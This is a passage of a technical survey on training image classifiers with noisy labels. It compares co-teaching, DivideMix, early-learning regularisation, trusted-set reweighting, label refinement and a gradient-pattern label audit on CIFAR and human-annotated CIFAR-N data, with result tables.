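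*Co-teaching* (Han, Yao and colleagues, 2018) uses two networks with different random starting parameters to try to keep a network from reinforcing its own mistakes in selecting examples. For every batch, each network selects the examples with the lowest losses, and the other network trains on them. The two networks make partly different mistakes, so a mislabelled example with a low loss in one may still have a high loss in the other.

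In epoch T, each network keeps the share

1 − η × min(T/10, 1)

of the batch. At 50% noise, this is 75% in epoch 5 and 50% from epoch 10 onwards. The formula needs the noise rate η, and Han and colleagues supplied the true value. A wrong guess can be costly. If the noise rate is 80% and the user assumes 50%, each network keeps 64 images from a batch of 128, although only about 26 images in the batch have right labels.

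Han and colleagues tested a nine-layer network on MNIST and averaged the accuracy over the last ten epochs. They compared co-teaching with an earlier method, MentorNet, in a version where a single network selects its own examples.

| Training | 20% symmetric | 50% symmetric | 45%, all to one other class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain cross-entropy | 94.1% | 66.1% | 56.5% |
| One network selecting for itself | 96.7% | 90.1% | 80.9% |
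| Co-teaching | 97.3% | 91.3% | 87.6% |

At 50% symmetric noise, nearly all of the gain comes from selection, and the second network adds about one point. It adds almost seven points when all the mislabelled examples in a class get the same wrong label. These errors are easier to learn, so a single network is more likely to select and reinforce them.

Kim, Ko and colleagues reran co-teaching on the CIFAR datasets with a ResNet-34 in *FINE Samples for Learning with Noisy Labels* (2021). On CIFAR-100, it beat plain training by 4.7 points at a stated noise rate of 20%, 6.6 points at 50% and 2.4 points at 80%. Its accuracy at 80% noise was only 20.5%. The gain rose and then fell as noise increased, as it did for gradient agreement filtering. On CIFAR-10, the gain was still growing at 80% noise, where co-teaching scored 66.3% and plain training 53.8%.

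Even perfect selection would leave only about 100 images per class on CIFAR-100 at that noise rate. Liu and colleagues add that the selected examples tend to be easy ones, whose gradients are already small, so the network learns little from them and they may not be varied enough for it to generalise well.

### DivideMix

DivideMix, which Li and colleagues published in 2020, discards suspect labels but keeps the images. It uses techniques from semi-supervised learning, in which a network trains on a few labelled images and many unlabelled ones. The method has six steps:

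1. **Warm-up.** Two networks train on all the labels with plain cross-entropy, for 10 epochs on CIFAR-10 and 30 on CIFAR-100.
2. **Division.** Before each later epoch, the method fits two bell curves to each network's losses on the whole training set. The clean probability w of an example is the probability that its loss belongs to the lower curve. Examples with w of at least 0.5 keep their labels (0.6 at the highest noise rate), and the rest become unlabelled images. Each network trains on the division made by the other.
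3. **Refinement.** The target for a labelled image becomes w times the given label plus 1−w times the network's own prediction.
4. **Guessing.** The target for an unlabelled image is the average prediction of both networks.
5. **Sharpening.** The method squares the probabilities in each target and rescales them to add up to one, which makes the target more decisive.
6. **Mixing.** It blends each image and its target with another random image and that image's target, and the network trains on the blends.

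For example, if an image labelled "truck" has w = 0.7 and the network predicts "truck" with probability 0.6 and "automobile" with 0.4, refinement gives 0.88 and 0.12, which sharpening turns into 0.98 and 0.02. If the image were unlabelled and both networks made this prediction, the target would be 0.69 and 0.31.

At high noise rates, a network can lower its loss by predicting the same class for every image. To prevent this, DivideMix also pushes the average prediction in each batch towards equal shares for all classes. This uses extra information, the assumption that all classes are about equally common, as they are in CIFAR.

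The table gives accuracy at the best epoch. Because Li and colleagues redrew labels from all classes, it also lists the actual share of wrong labels.

| Stated rate | CIFAR-10: wrong labels | Plain | DivideMix | CIFAR-100: wrong labels | Plain | DivideMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 18% | 86.8% | 96.1% | 19.8% | 62.0% | 77.3% |
| 50% | 45% | 79.4% | 94.6% | 49.5% | 46.7% | 74.6% |
| 80% | 72% | 62.9% | 93.2% | 79.2% | 19.9% | 60.2% |
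| 90% | 81% | 42.7% | 76.0% | 89.1% | 10.1% | 31.5% |

At every noise rate, DivideMix's accuracy over the last ten epochs was less than one point below its peak, so it also avoids nearly all of the late decline.

In an appendix, Li and colleagues repeated the test with noise that always changes a label to a wrong class. DivideMix then reached 94.3% on CIFAR-10 at 60% noise and 79.8% at 80%. These results agree well with those of the original test, where accuracy was 93.2% with 72% of labels actually wrong and 76.0% with 81%. Accuracy therefore hardly changes up to 72% wrong labels, then drops by 13 points between 72% and 80%.

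### When the losses do not separate

The division step works only if warm-up leaves clean and wrong examples with different losses. With 40% asymmetric noise on CIFAR-10, the network was making overconfident predictions after ten epochs and most losses were close to zero, so the two curves could not be used to separate clean examples from wrong ones. Li and colleagues solved this by penalising confident predictions during warm-up, and DivideMix reached 93.4% accuracy.

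The problem with high symmetric noise is different. Clean and mislabelled examples have similar losses, which probably also hampers a changing clipping threshold. With 81% wrong labels on CIFAR-10, a network that has learned the noisy label probabilities has a loss of 1.66 on clean examples and 2.41 on mislabelled ones.

Kim and colleagues therefore selected examples by their features, the numbers that the network computes just before its class scores. For all images with the same given label, their method finds the direction along which the squared components of the feature vectors z have the largest sum. This direction is the first eigenvector of the sum of zzᵀ over those images. Each image's score is its squared component along that direction. The method fits two bell curves to the scores and treats the images in the higher-scoring group as clean.

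This can work even when most of the labels are wrong. Suppose that all feature vectors have length one, that images of the same class share a direction, and that the directions of different classes are at right angles. With 81% wrong labels, 19% of the images labelled "truck" are trucks and 9% come from each of the other nine classes. The truck direction is the strongest, so the method finds it. In this ideal case, the method would fail only at the identifiability limit of 90%. Kim and colleagues' proof covers two classes and is useful only if clean examples outnumber the wrong ones that carry the same label.

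On CIFAR-10 with 81% wrong labels, replacing the loss-based division in DivideMix with this one raised accuracy from 76.0% to 90.5%. With 72% wrong labels, the gain was only 0.3 points. The sharp drop in DivideMix's accuracy therefore came mostly from poor selection, since the labels still held enough information to reach 90% accuracy.

On CIFAR-100 at a stated noise rate of 90%, the new selection raised accuracy only from 31.5% to 34.3%. The main problem may be a lack of data. By the 1/s² rule, each dataset's noisy training set is equivalent to about 500 clean images, which is 50 per class for CIFAR-10 but only five for CIFAR-100.

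### Early-learning regularisation as a change to the gradient

Early-learning regularisation, which Liu and colleagues also introduced in 2020, adds a term to the cross-entropy loss instead of sorting examples into clean and wrong. The term is λ log(1 − p·t), where p is the network's current prediction for an image, the target t is a running average of its past predictions for that image, and λ sets the term's strength. The product p·t is found by multiplying the two probabilities for each class and adding the results. The loss falls when the prediction agrees with the target.

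The new loss changes the error term p − y in the gradient to p − y + λg, where the entry of g for class c is

g_c = p_c / (1 − p·t) × Σ (t_k − t_c) p_k,

with the sum running over all classes k. The entry is negative for the class that the target favours most, so training raises that class's score.

A case with two classes shows the effect. Let both the prediction and the target for a truck be 0.9 for "truck" and 0.1 for "ship". Then g is −0.4 for "truck" and +0.4 for "ship". With λ = 2, the gradient for the "truck" score changes as follows:

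| Given label | Cross-entropy alone | With early-learning regularisation |
|---|---|---|
| truck | −0.1 | −0.9 |
| ship | +0.9 | +0.1 |

The right label now produces a gradient nine times as large as the wrong one does, whereas before the ratio was reversed. As the network becomes more certain, g approaches −0.5 for the class it favours, so clean examples keep a large gradient after their ordinary error has vanished.

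The method preserves early mistakes in the same way. If the network assigned a probability of 0.9 to "ship" for a correctly labelled truck, the added term would cancel most of the correct label's effect on training. Small-loss selection can also reinforce the network's own mistakes.

Liu and colleagues tested the method with a ResNet-34. The rates are stated ones, with labels redrawn from all classes.

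| Stated rate | CIFAR-10, plain | CIFAR-10, regularised | CIFAR-100, plain | CIFAR-100, regularised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 87.0% | 91.2% | 58.7% | 74.2% |
| 40% | 81.9% | 89.2% | 48.2% | 68.3% |
| 60% | 74.1% | 86.1% | 37.4% | 59.3% |
| 80% | 53.8% | 73.9% | 18.1% | 29.8% |

Changing how the learning rate falls during training raised the 73.9% to 80.7%, so the training schedule matters a lot at this noise rate.

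An extended version adds a second network, mixing, and a running average of the network's weights. At a stated noise rate of 80%, it scored 93.3% on CIFAR-10 and 60.8% on CIFAR-100 at its best epoch. At 90%, its best-epoch scores were 78.7% and 33.4%. These scores match or slightly exceed those of DivideMix, although the method never divides the examples or discards a label.

### Do these methods last because they stop trusting labels?

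If learning from images without their labels is what helps, it should matter more as the noise rate rises. Kim and colleagues used their feature-based selection in both co-teaching, which drops the suspect images, and DivideMix, which keeps them as unlabelled images:

| Stated rate | CIFAR-10, suspects dropped | CIFAR-10, suspects kept | CIFAR-100, suspects dropped | CIFAR-100, suspects kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
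| 20% | 92.0% | 96.1% | 71.1% | 79.1% |
| 50% | 87.5% | 94.9% | 64.7% | 74.6% |
| 80% | 74.2% | 93.5% | 31.6% | 61.0% |

The gap grows from 4 to 19 points on CIFAR-10 and from 8 to 29 on CIFAR-100, as the explanation predicts. The tuning of DivideMix is also consistent with this explanation. Li and colleagues used a small validation set to choose the weight on the loss for unlabelled images, and their chosen weight for CIFAR-10 rose from 0 to 50 as the stated noise rate went from 20% to 90%.

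But the two columns for each dataset also differ in the network, the training schedule and the use of mixing. Mixing makes a large difference at high noise. When Liu and colleagues added it to their basic method on CIFAR-10, accuracy rose by 0.2 points at a stated noise rate of 40%, but by 8.9 points at 80%, from 72.5% to 81.4%. At 80%, averaging the weights added 4.0 points and using a second network added 1.0. All three together brought accuracy to 88.6%.

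Mixing can blend right and wrong labels alike, so it does not require identifying which labels are wrong. It probably helps by making memorisation harder, since the network never trains on the same blend twice. Mixing is far from enough by itself. On CIFAR-10 at a stated noise rate of 80%, plain cross-entropy with mixing reached 71.6% accuracy at its best epoch but averaged 46.7% over the last ten.

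DivideMix's own ablations remove one part at a time. The scores are for the best epoch.

| Version | CIFAR-10, 80% | CIFAR-10, 90% | CIFAR-100, 80% | CIFAR-100, 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 93.2% | 76.0% | 60.2% | 31.5% |
| Two networks in training, one for testing | 93.0% | 75.5% | 58.3% | 29.9% |
| One network throughout | 92.6% | 74.3% | 56.7% | 27.7% |
| No label refinement | 93.0% | 73.7% | 58.7% | 26.9% |
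| One network, standard semi-supervised training | 89.7% | 70.1% | 55.3% | 25.0% |

Letting a network divide its own data lowers accuracy by between 0.4 and 2.2 points, as the second and third rows show, so self-reinforcement is real but fairly mild in this method. The simplest version still does far better than plain training, so most of the gain comes from dividing the data and then applying standard semi-supervised training. Li and colleagues did not test a version that divides the data the same way but discards the suspect images, which would have shown more directly how much those images contribute.

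Overall, the evidence supports a broader version of the explanation. Training on all the images, with targets that come partly from the network's own predictions, helps greatly at high noise rates. It seems to matter much less whether a method discards suspect labels, as DivideMix does, or counteracts them in the gradient.

### Weighting examples by a trusted set

A trusted set provides a direction to learn in that does not come from the noisy labels. Mengye Ren and colleagues used one in 2018 to choose a weight for every training example. Zhang, Holtz and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Meta-Learning with Noisy Labels*, analyse a simplified form of the method. Each step has four parts:

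1. Compute a tentative update of the network with the current weights.
2. Measure the loss on the trusted set after this update.
3. Change each example's weight in the direction that lowers this loss, and keep it between 0 and 1.
4. Go back to the original network and do the actual update with the new weights.

Let gᵢ be the gradient of training example i, wᵢ its weight, and v the gradient of the trusted loss. The tentative update subtracts η′ Σ wᵢgᵢ from the parameters, where η′ is the learning rate. Raising wᵢ slightly therefore changes the trusted loss by about −η′ gᵢ·v for each unit of weight. An example gains weight if its gradient points in a similar direction to v, and loses weight if the two conflict. This method resembles comparing an example with a second noisy batch, except that the trusted gradient does not reverse when most training labels are wrong.

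Zhang, Holtz and colleagues prove that training goes through three phases. Their theorem covers two classes, a squared loss and very wide networks. It also assumes that images of the same class affect the network in similar ways and images of different classes in opposite ways.

- Early on, the weights of clean examples rise to 1 and those of wrong examples fall to 0. This takes less time if the trusted set is larger and the classes are further apart.
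- The weights then stay there while the network learns the trusted set.
- Once the loss on the trusted set is close to zero, nothing guarantees that the weights still separate clean from wrong examples.

The last phase follows from the product gᵢ·v. Once the network fits the trusted labels, v is close to zero, and small approximation errors determine how the example weights change. In an experiment with two MNIST digits, the weights of the wrong examples slowly moved away from zero. A large network can fit a thousand trusted images quickly, so the filter may stop working while the network still has many wrong labels left to memorise.

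Zhang, Holtz and colleagues propose comparing features instead of gradients, and counting a similarity as positive if the two labels agree and negative if they differ. This signal does not depend on the remaining error on the trusted set, so it should not fade the way the gradient signal does. It also takes less computation.

The theorem puts no limit on the noise rate, but accuracy still falls as noise increases. In *Efficient Bilevel Optimization for Meta Label Correction in Noisy Label Learning*, Nguyen and Ta (2026) compared several methods using a small ResNet-32, 1,000 images with trusted labels and 49,000 with noisy labels. Corrupting a label always changed it to another class. Their method, EBOMLC, trains a second small network to produce a corrected label from an image's features and given label. The trusted set guides both networks.

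| Method | CIFAR-10, 0% | CIFAR-10, 60% | CIFAR-10, 80% | CIFAR-100, 0% | CIFAR-100, 60% | CIFAR-100, 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ren's reweighting | 85.2% | 72.2% | 55.8% | 58.8% | 37.7% | 19.0% |
| DivideMix | 91.3% | 82.5% | 77.7% | 66.3% | 48.6% | 11.2% |
| EBOMLC | 92.9% | 83.5% | 76.0% | 67.1% | 50.0% | 35.4% |

Reweighting can only reduce the influence of a wrong label, while relabelling can turn the image into a useful example. This difference may explain part of EBOMLC's lead over reweighting, though EBOMLC also leads by eight points on clean labels.

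DivideMix's 11.2% on CIFAR-100 is far below the 60.0% that Li and colleagues reported for the same type and rate of noise. Nguyen and Ta used a smaller network, 120 epochs instead of 300, and no data augmentation. Their network may have learned too little during warm-up to separate the losses, but Nguyen and Ta give only final accuracies, so the cause remains unclear. DivideMix's high scores depend on the training setup as well as the algorithm.

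A model can overfit its trusted set. Nguyen and Ta found this in a simpler version of label correction that they also tested. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 hardly depended on how good the other labels were, at 67.8% without noise and 67.6% with 80% noise.

A thousand trusted labels also help a lot at high noise rates. By the 1/s² rule, 49,000 CIFAR-10 images with 80% wrong labels are equivalent to only about 600 clean ones, fewer than the trusted set contains. On CIFAR-100, they are equivalent to about 1,800. A method that has a trusted set therefore has a large advantage when compared with one that doesn't.

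### Results from 2025 and 2026

Some recent work aims for simpler methods. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Adaptive Label Refinement for Label Noise Learning*, use one network, no trusted set and no pretraining. After 30 epochs of ordinary training, they replace each label a little at a time:

new target = 0.9 × old target + 0.1 × current prediction.

Seven epochs later, less than half of the original label remains, and after 44 epochs, only about 1% is left. From then on, the network learns almost entirely from its own past predictions, so it has to learn nearly all it can from the given labels during the early epochs. A second term in the loss rewards confident predictions, which helps the network learn the clean examples fully.

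With the same settings throughout, the method reached 89.0% on CIFAR-10 and 62.6% on CIFAR-100 at a stated rate of 60%, and 78.5% and 32.0% at 80%. Without the confidence term, the scores at 80% were 74.2% and 31.7%. Without either the confidence term or relabelling, they were 26.3% and 9.1%. Relabelling accounts for most of the gain, as the broader explanation predicts. But the 52-point gain on CIFAR-10 is partly due to a weak baseline. Li and colleagues measured accuracy close to 26.3% for plain training over its last epochs, but 62.9% at its best epoch.

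The table compares methods at a stated noise rate of 80% and lists what each used besides the noisy training labels. In the first five rows, corrupted labels were redrawn from all classes, including the correct one, while in the last two every corrupted label is wrong.

| Method | Extra information | Wrong labels, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-teaching (2018), rerun by Kim and colleagues | noise rate | 72%, 79% | 66.3% | 20.5% |
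| Early-learning regularisation (2020) | validation set for tuning | 72%, 79% | 73.9% | 29.8% |
| DivideMix (2020) | equal class sizes, validation set for tuning | 72%, 79% | 93.2% | 60.2% |
| DivideMix with feature-based selection (2021) | same as DivideMix | 72%, 79% | 93.5% | 61.0% |
| Adaptive label refinement (2025) | none | 72%, 79% | 78.5% | 32.0% |
| DivideMix (2020) | equal class sizes, validation set for tuning | 80%, 80% | 79.8% | 60.0% |
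| EBOMLC (2026) | 1,000 trusted labels | 80%, 80% | 76.0% | 35.4% |

The two recent methods are simpler than DivideMix but do not beat it at this noise rate. Neither Zhang, Cheng and colleagues nor Nguyen and Ta tested a 90% rate. The 90.5% that Kim and colleagues reported for CIFAR-10 in 2021 is still the highest score at that stated rate among the methods compared here.

### Features from other data

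Another way to rely less on the noisy labels is to use features learned from other images. *LiNC* (Moturu, Taati and Goldenberg, 2026) starts from a vision transformer trained on ImageNet and retrains only its last block and its classifier on ten sets of medical images. The method therefore uses what the network learned from more than a million photographs, but needs no trusted set for the medical task.

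LiNC gives every training image a trust value between 0 and 1, which sets how much of the target comes from the given label and how much from the network's prediction. Trust falls when the loss on the given label exceeds the entropy of the prediction. If the network gives one class a probability of 0.9 and another 0.1, the entropy is 0.33. The loss is 0.11 if the given label is the first class, so trust rises, and 2.30 if it is the second, so trust falls.

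After five epochs, the method fits three bell curves to the trust values and relabels only the images in the lowest group. Moturu and colleagues found that with two curves, the method changed too many correct labels on borderline images.

At 50% symmetric noise, the results again depend on the epoch. The table averages accuracy over the eight datasets with more than two classes.

| Training | Best epoch | Last epoch |
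|---|---|---|
| Plain cross-entropy | 82.2% | 54.7% |
| LiNC | 83.3% | 79.5% |

Even with most of the network frozen, plain training memorised enough wrong labels to lose 27 points after its best epoch. LiNC prevented most of that loss but improved the best epoch's result by only about one point. With these pretrained features, stopping plain training near its best epoch would therefore give nearly all of LiNC's benefit at 50% noise.

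The other two datasets have only two classes, so flipping half of the labels should leave no information about the true class. But plain training ended with 78.8% accuracy on one of them, a set of chest X-rays. The noise there was probably lower than stated, perhaps because some redrawn labels were correct. Moturu and colleagues did not test rates above 50%, so it is unclear whether the pretrained features would still allow a good early peak at 80 or 90% noise.

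## Human labelling errors and unknown noise rates

Nearly all results above 50% noise come from symmetric noise at a rate the researchers set. With a real dataset, people usually don't know how many labels are wrong or which classes the mislabelled images were assigned to. On CIFAR-10, human errors harm most methods more than random errors with the same class confusions. Errors from image searches mostly do less harm than symmetric noise but are harder to counteract. Researchers can estimate the noise rate without clean labels, most easily before a network has fitted the wrong labels.

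### Human errors and random errors with the same confusions

Wei and colleagues built the CIFAR-N label sets from the answers of paid annotators. They also made a synthetic copy of each set by counting how often the annotators mistook each class for each other class, then drawing random labels with the same frequencies. A human set and its copy therefore have the same noise rate and the same confusions, and differ only in which images of a class have the wrong labels.

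The table shows how many points of accuracy each method gained when it trained on the copy instead of the human labels. A negative number means the human errors did less harm.

| Method | CIFAR-10N random 1 (17% wrong) | CIFAR-10N worst (40%) | CIFAR-100N (40%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain cross-entropy | 6.0 | 9.0 | 1.2 |
| Correction with an estimated transition matrix | 4.8 | 7.1 | −0.1 |
| Co-teaching+, a later version of co-teaching | 0.9 | 2.6 | −0.6 |
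| DivideMix | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Early-learning regularisation | −0.8 | −1.6 | 1.1 |

Wei and colleagues attribute the gaps on CIFAR-10 to annotators mislabelling mainly ambiguous images. A truck that looks like an automobile is easy to fit as an automobile, so the network memorises the error sooner. To check that human errors depend on the image, they divided each class into five clusters of similar images. The pattern of human errors differed between clusters, while the pattern in the synthetic copy was nearly the same in all five. Correction with a transition matrix assumes one pattern per class, which may be why it lost so much accuracy on the human labels.

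Early-learning regularisation did slightly better with human errors on all five CIFAR-10N sets. On CIFAR-100N, five of the eleven methods did better with human errors, though no gap there exceeded 1.3 points. Some of the CIFAR-100N errors are debatable. A photograph of a man holding a flatfish is officially labelled "flatfish", but annotators tended to choose "man".

This comparison doesn't test human errors against symmetric noise, because the copies keep the annotators' confusions, which are far from uniform. About 20% of snakes and worms in CIFAR-100N have each other's label, and in most classes the wrong labels come mainly from fewer than four other classes. For pine trees, shrews and streetcars, the most common label is wrong, although only 40% of all labels in the dataset are. A learner that predicts the most common label would get these classes wrong even with unlimited data.

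### Errors from image searches

*Beyond Synthetic Noise* (Jiang, Huang and colleagues, 2019) compared label errors from web image searches with symmetric noise at ten rates from 0 to 80%. The researchers searched Google Images for the classes of two datasets, Mini-ImageNet (100 kinds of object) and Stanford Cars (196 car models). Three to five people checked whether each image matched its class. The researchers then replaced a chosen share of the original training images with web images that did not match. For the symmetric version, they kept the original images and changed the labels.

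Their own method, MentorMix, trains on blends of two images and is more likely to choose a low-loss image as the second. The table shows accuracy at the best epoch, averaged over the ten noise rates.

| Dataset and starting network | Symmetric: plain | Symmetric: MentorMix | Web: plain | Web: MentorMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mini-ImageNet, from scratch | 58.3% | 70.9% | 64.9% | 67.0% |
| Stanford Cars, from scratch | 53.8% | 67.7% | 77.7% | 83.6% |
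| Mini-ImageNet, pretrained | 82.3% | 84.2% | 81.6% | 83.3% |
| Stanford Cars, pretrained | 70.0% | 78.2% | 82.4% | 86.9% |

Web errors did less harm than symmetric noise in three of the four comparisons, by up to 24 points. In the fourth, the pretrained network on Mini-ImageNet, the two did nearly equal harm. But MentorMix also helped less with web errors. At 50% noise on Mini-ImageNet, it improved on plain training by 16.3 points with symmetric noise and by 2.4 points with web errors. On Stanford Cars with web errors, a network trained from scratch with well-tuned dropout scored 84.1%, slightly more than MentorMix.

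Jiang and colleagues suggest that web errors are milder because the wrong images resemble the right ones. Another likely reason is that the wrong images often show something outside the dataset's classes. Labelling a truck "ship" conflicts with the labels on other trucks, but an object from outside the classes has no correctly labelled examples to conflict with. Relabelling can't fix such an image, because none of the available labels is correct. CIFAR annotators had to choose among the dataset's own classes, so their errors aren't of this kind.

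Accuracy also declined much less late in training with web errors, and hardly at all on Stanford Cars, so early stopping has little accuracy to recover there. If gradient agreement filtering works mainly by blocking late updates, as its CIFAR results suggest, it would probably help little on such data either. Jiang and colleagues did not test a method that compares gradients.

### Why repeated mistakes can look like agreement

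Similar errors give examples similar gradients. In a network's last layer, the dot product of two examples' gradients splits into two factors, as Dang, Nguyen and Inoue show in *Detecting and Rectifying Noisy Labels* (2025):

gᵢ·gⱼ = (eᵢ·eⱼ) × (zᵢ·zⱼ).

Here e is the error p − y, the predicted probabilities minus the label, and z is the vector of features that enters the last layer. Two examples therefore have well-aligned gradients if they have the same label and similar features, even if that label is wrong.

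In an untrained network with ten classes, two cat images that are both labelled "dog" have identical error terms (cosine 1). If one is labelled "dog" and the other "ship", the cosine is −1/9. When all mislabelled cats are labelled "dog", their average error term is nine times as long as when their labels are spread evenly over the nine wrong classes. With 100 classes, it is 99 times as long.

A rough count shows how concentrated labelling errors could affect agreement filtering. Suppose there are 100 classes, 40% of the labels are wrong, and each of two microbatches contains one image per true class. In about 36 classes, both images are correctly labelled. If errors are spread evenly over the other classes, the two microbatches give images of the same true class the same wrong label about once in six steps. If the errors of each class go to only four others, this happens about four times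 in every step. These repeated mistakes matter little early in training, when the 36 correct pairs dominate. Late in training, the gradients of correctly labelled images have nearly vanished, so repeated mistakes could supply much of the remaining agreement and let harmful steps through.

Concentrated errors can also increase disagreement between gradients. A snake labelled "worm" and a worm labelled "snake" have similar features and opposite error terms, so their gradients conflict strongly. This may be why Chaubard and colleagues measured cosine distances of up to 1.6 on CIFAR-100N. Repeated mistakes that pass the filter's test may partly explain why the filter helped less on that dataset than with symmetric noise.

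Concentrated errors are also a problem for methods that don't compare gradients. *An assessment of data-centric methods for label noise identification in remote sensing* (Kröber, Hoxha and Roscher, 2026) tested three ways of finding and removing wrong labels on two sets of aerial and satellite images, UCMerced and EuroSAT. Averaged over methods, datasets and types of noise, cleaning raised test accuracy by 2.6 points at 10% noise, 11.2 at 30%, 15.5 at 50% and 4.1 at 70%. With 70% noise concentrated on a few wrong classes, retraining on the cleaned data mostly gave lower accuracy than training on the noisy data.

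At a 70% noise rate, the methods could still reduce the share of wrong labels on UCMerced, but not on EuroSAT. The number of classes may explain the difference. In the concentrated setting, errors go to about a quarter of the possible wrong classes. EuroSAT has ten classes, so the errors are split between roughly two wrong classes, each of which gets about as many labels as the right class, or more. UCMerced has 21 classes, so the errors are split among about five wrong classes, which get 14% of the labels each, while the right class gets 30%.

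### Finding wrong labels after a network has fitted them

A network that has memorised a wrong label gives it a low loss and a short gradient, just as it does for a right one. The label-swap audit of Li, Fan and colleagues (November 2026) therefore ignores the gradient's length and uses only its pattern, meaning how it is distributed over the parameters. The audit needs the trained network and its training examples, but no clean labels. It has five steps:

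1. For each example, compute the gradient for the given label over part of the network's last four blocks (about three million parameters in one of the networks). Take the absolute values and divide them by their sum.
2. For each class, average the patterns of all examples with that label, leaving out the example under test.
3. Measure how well the example fits its label. The fit is the cosine between its pattern and the average for its label, minus its highest cosine with the average for any other class.
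4. Give the example the label of that closest other class, and compute its gradient, pattern and fit again.
5. Flag the example if the new label fits better.

Suppose an image of a cat is labelled "dog". Its cosine is 0.60 with the dog average and 0.65 with the cat average, so its fit is −0.05. If the label is changed to "cat", the cosines become 0.80 with the cat average and 0.60 with the dog average, and the fit rises to 0.20. The audit therefore flags the image and proposes "cat". Nobody has to set a threshold, because the audit compares the image's fit under the two labels.

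Dividing by the sum removes the effect of the network's confidence. Let p be the probability of the given label y, and let ∇f_c be the gradient of the score for class c. The gradient of cross-entropy is

−(1−p)∇f_y + Σ p_c ∇f_c,

where the sum runs over the other classes. Writing each p_c as (1−p) r_c, where r_c is that class's share of the remaining probability, turns this into

−(1−p) × (∇f_y − Σ r_c ∇f_c).

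The factor 1−p multiplies every entry, so it cancels when the audit divides by the sum. If p rises from 0.9 to 0.999 and nothing else changes, the gradient shrinks by a factor of 100 but keeps the same pattern.

Fitting a label also alters the network's features, so the algebra doesn't guarantee that the audit works on a fitted network. Li, Fan and colleagues measured detection by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen wrong label gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. When they used only the last layer, the average AUC fell from 0.957 after two epochs to 0.654 after 40. With the last four blocks, it was still 0.958 after 40 epochs, probably because fitting changes the earlier layers less.

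### How much the audit finds

The main experiments used two networks pretrained on ImageNet, a vision transformer and a convolutional network. After 40 epochs, both had fitted 99 to 100% of the wrong labels. On the "worst" labels of CIFAR-10N, the fit under the given label alone had an AUC of 0.94 to 0.96, and the full audit reached 0.965 and 0.954. The loss and the gradient size had AUCs of only 0.73 to 0.76.

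The share of examples that the audit flags is also an estimate of the noise rate. The table gives this estimate for the vision transformer, next to the simplest alternative, the share of training images on which the network's prediction differs from the given label.

| Labels | Actually wrong | Audit, 2 epochs | Predictions, 2 epochs | Audit, 40 epochs | Predictions, 40 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
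| CIFAR-10, clean | 0% | 1.3% | 1.1% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10N random 1 | 16.5% | 17.4% | 17.7% | 11.8% | 0.1% |
| CIFAR-10, symmetric | 20.3% | 21.8% | 22.0% | 19.4% | 0.2% |
| CIFAR-10N worst | 39.4% | 38.8% | 39.5% | 28.9% | 0.6% |
| CIFAR-10, symmetric | 58.4% | 59.2% | 61.0% | 54.8% | 1.9% |
| CIFAR-100N | 41.3% | 40.3% | 42.0% | 19.2% | 0.0% |

After two epochs, counting disagreements works almost as well as the audit. After 40 epochs, counting disagreements finds almost nothing, while the audit still finds nearly all of the symmetric noise and about three quarters of the "worst" human errors. The audit is therefore most useful to someone who receives a finished network without its earlier versions.

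The audit's estimate equals the true noise rate times its recall (the share of wrong labels it flags), divided by its precision (the share of flagged labels that are wrong). On the "worst" labels, recall was 72% and precision 97%, so the estimate is too low. Li, Fan and colleagues describe the estimate from a fitted network as a lower bound on the noise rate. That holds in most of their experiments, but with 1,000 species of plants and animals and 40% symmetric noise, the audit flagged 42.5% of the labels.

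### Comparison with confident learning

Confident learning, an older method described by Kröber and colleagues, estimates the noise rate and finds the wrong labels. It splits the data into parts and predicts each part with a network trained on the others, so that no network has memorised the labels it is used to check. The average predicted probability of each class then serves as the threshold for that class. If the threshold for "cat" is 0.6, an image labelled "dog" with a "cat" probability of 0.7 counts as a likely cat. Counting such cases gives an estimate of how many images of each class were labelled as each other class, and the method removes the images with suspect labels.

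Li, Fan and colleagues compared confident learning with their audit on the vision transformer in eleven noisy settings. Confident learning had an average AUC of 0.969, against 0.958 for the audit, a difference that could be chance. Its estimates of the noise rate averaged 93% of the true rate, while the audit's averaged 74%. But 94% of the labels the audit flagged were wrong, against 85% for confident learning.

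They also removed the flagged examples and trained again. The table shows the test accuracy for six of the settings.

| Labels | Wrong | No cleaning | After the audit | After confident learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10N random 1 | 17% | 91.0% | 95.6% | 96.8% |
| CIFAR-10N worst | 40% | 72.1% | 89.1% | 90.5% |
| CIFAR-100N | 40% | 68.9% | 75.7% | 78.9% |
| CIFAR-10, symmetric | 20% | 90.6% | 98.1% | 98.3% |
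| CIFAR-10, symmetric | 60% | 48.1% | 94.7% | 94.0% |
| CIFAR-100, symmetric | 60% | 54.1% | 86.9% | 83.2% |

Averaged over all eleven settings, the two methods are almost equal, at 90.2% for the audit and 90.3% for confident learning. But confident learning did better in all six settings with human or web errors, while the audit did better in four of the five with symmetric noise. For real datasets, this favours confident learning if retraining is practical.

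The first and fourth rows have similar noise rates, so they also allow a rough comparison of human and symmetric noise. Human errors did about as much harm here but were harder to remove. Without cleaning, accuracy was 91.0% with human errors and 90.6% with symmetric ones. After the audit, it was 95.6% and 98.1%.

The largest gain, 47 points at 60% symmetric noise, is measured against a network that had trained far past its best epoch. After two epochs, the same network disagreed with 61.0% of the labels when 58.4% were wrong, which suggests a true accuracy of about 93% by the formula for accuracy on noisy validation labels. Early stopping would therefore probably have achieved most of the gain without any cleaning.

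The audit takes 14 seconds for 5,000 examples and about two and a half minutes for all 50,000 images. Confident learning takes about 23 minutes for all 50,000 because it has to train four more networks, so the audit is roughly nine times as fast on the same number of images. Both methods still need another full training run to benefit from the cleaning.

### Where the audit is weak

The audit misses errors between similar classes more often than other errors, and these are the errors human annotators are most likely to make. In CIFAR-100N, about a third of the wrong labels name a class from the same superclass as the true one, such as one kind of tree for another. The audit found 28% of these errors and 54% of the rest. In the dataset of 1,000 species, it found 97% of the labels that had been changed to a random species, but only 49% of those changed to a related one.

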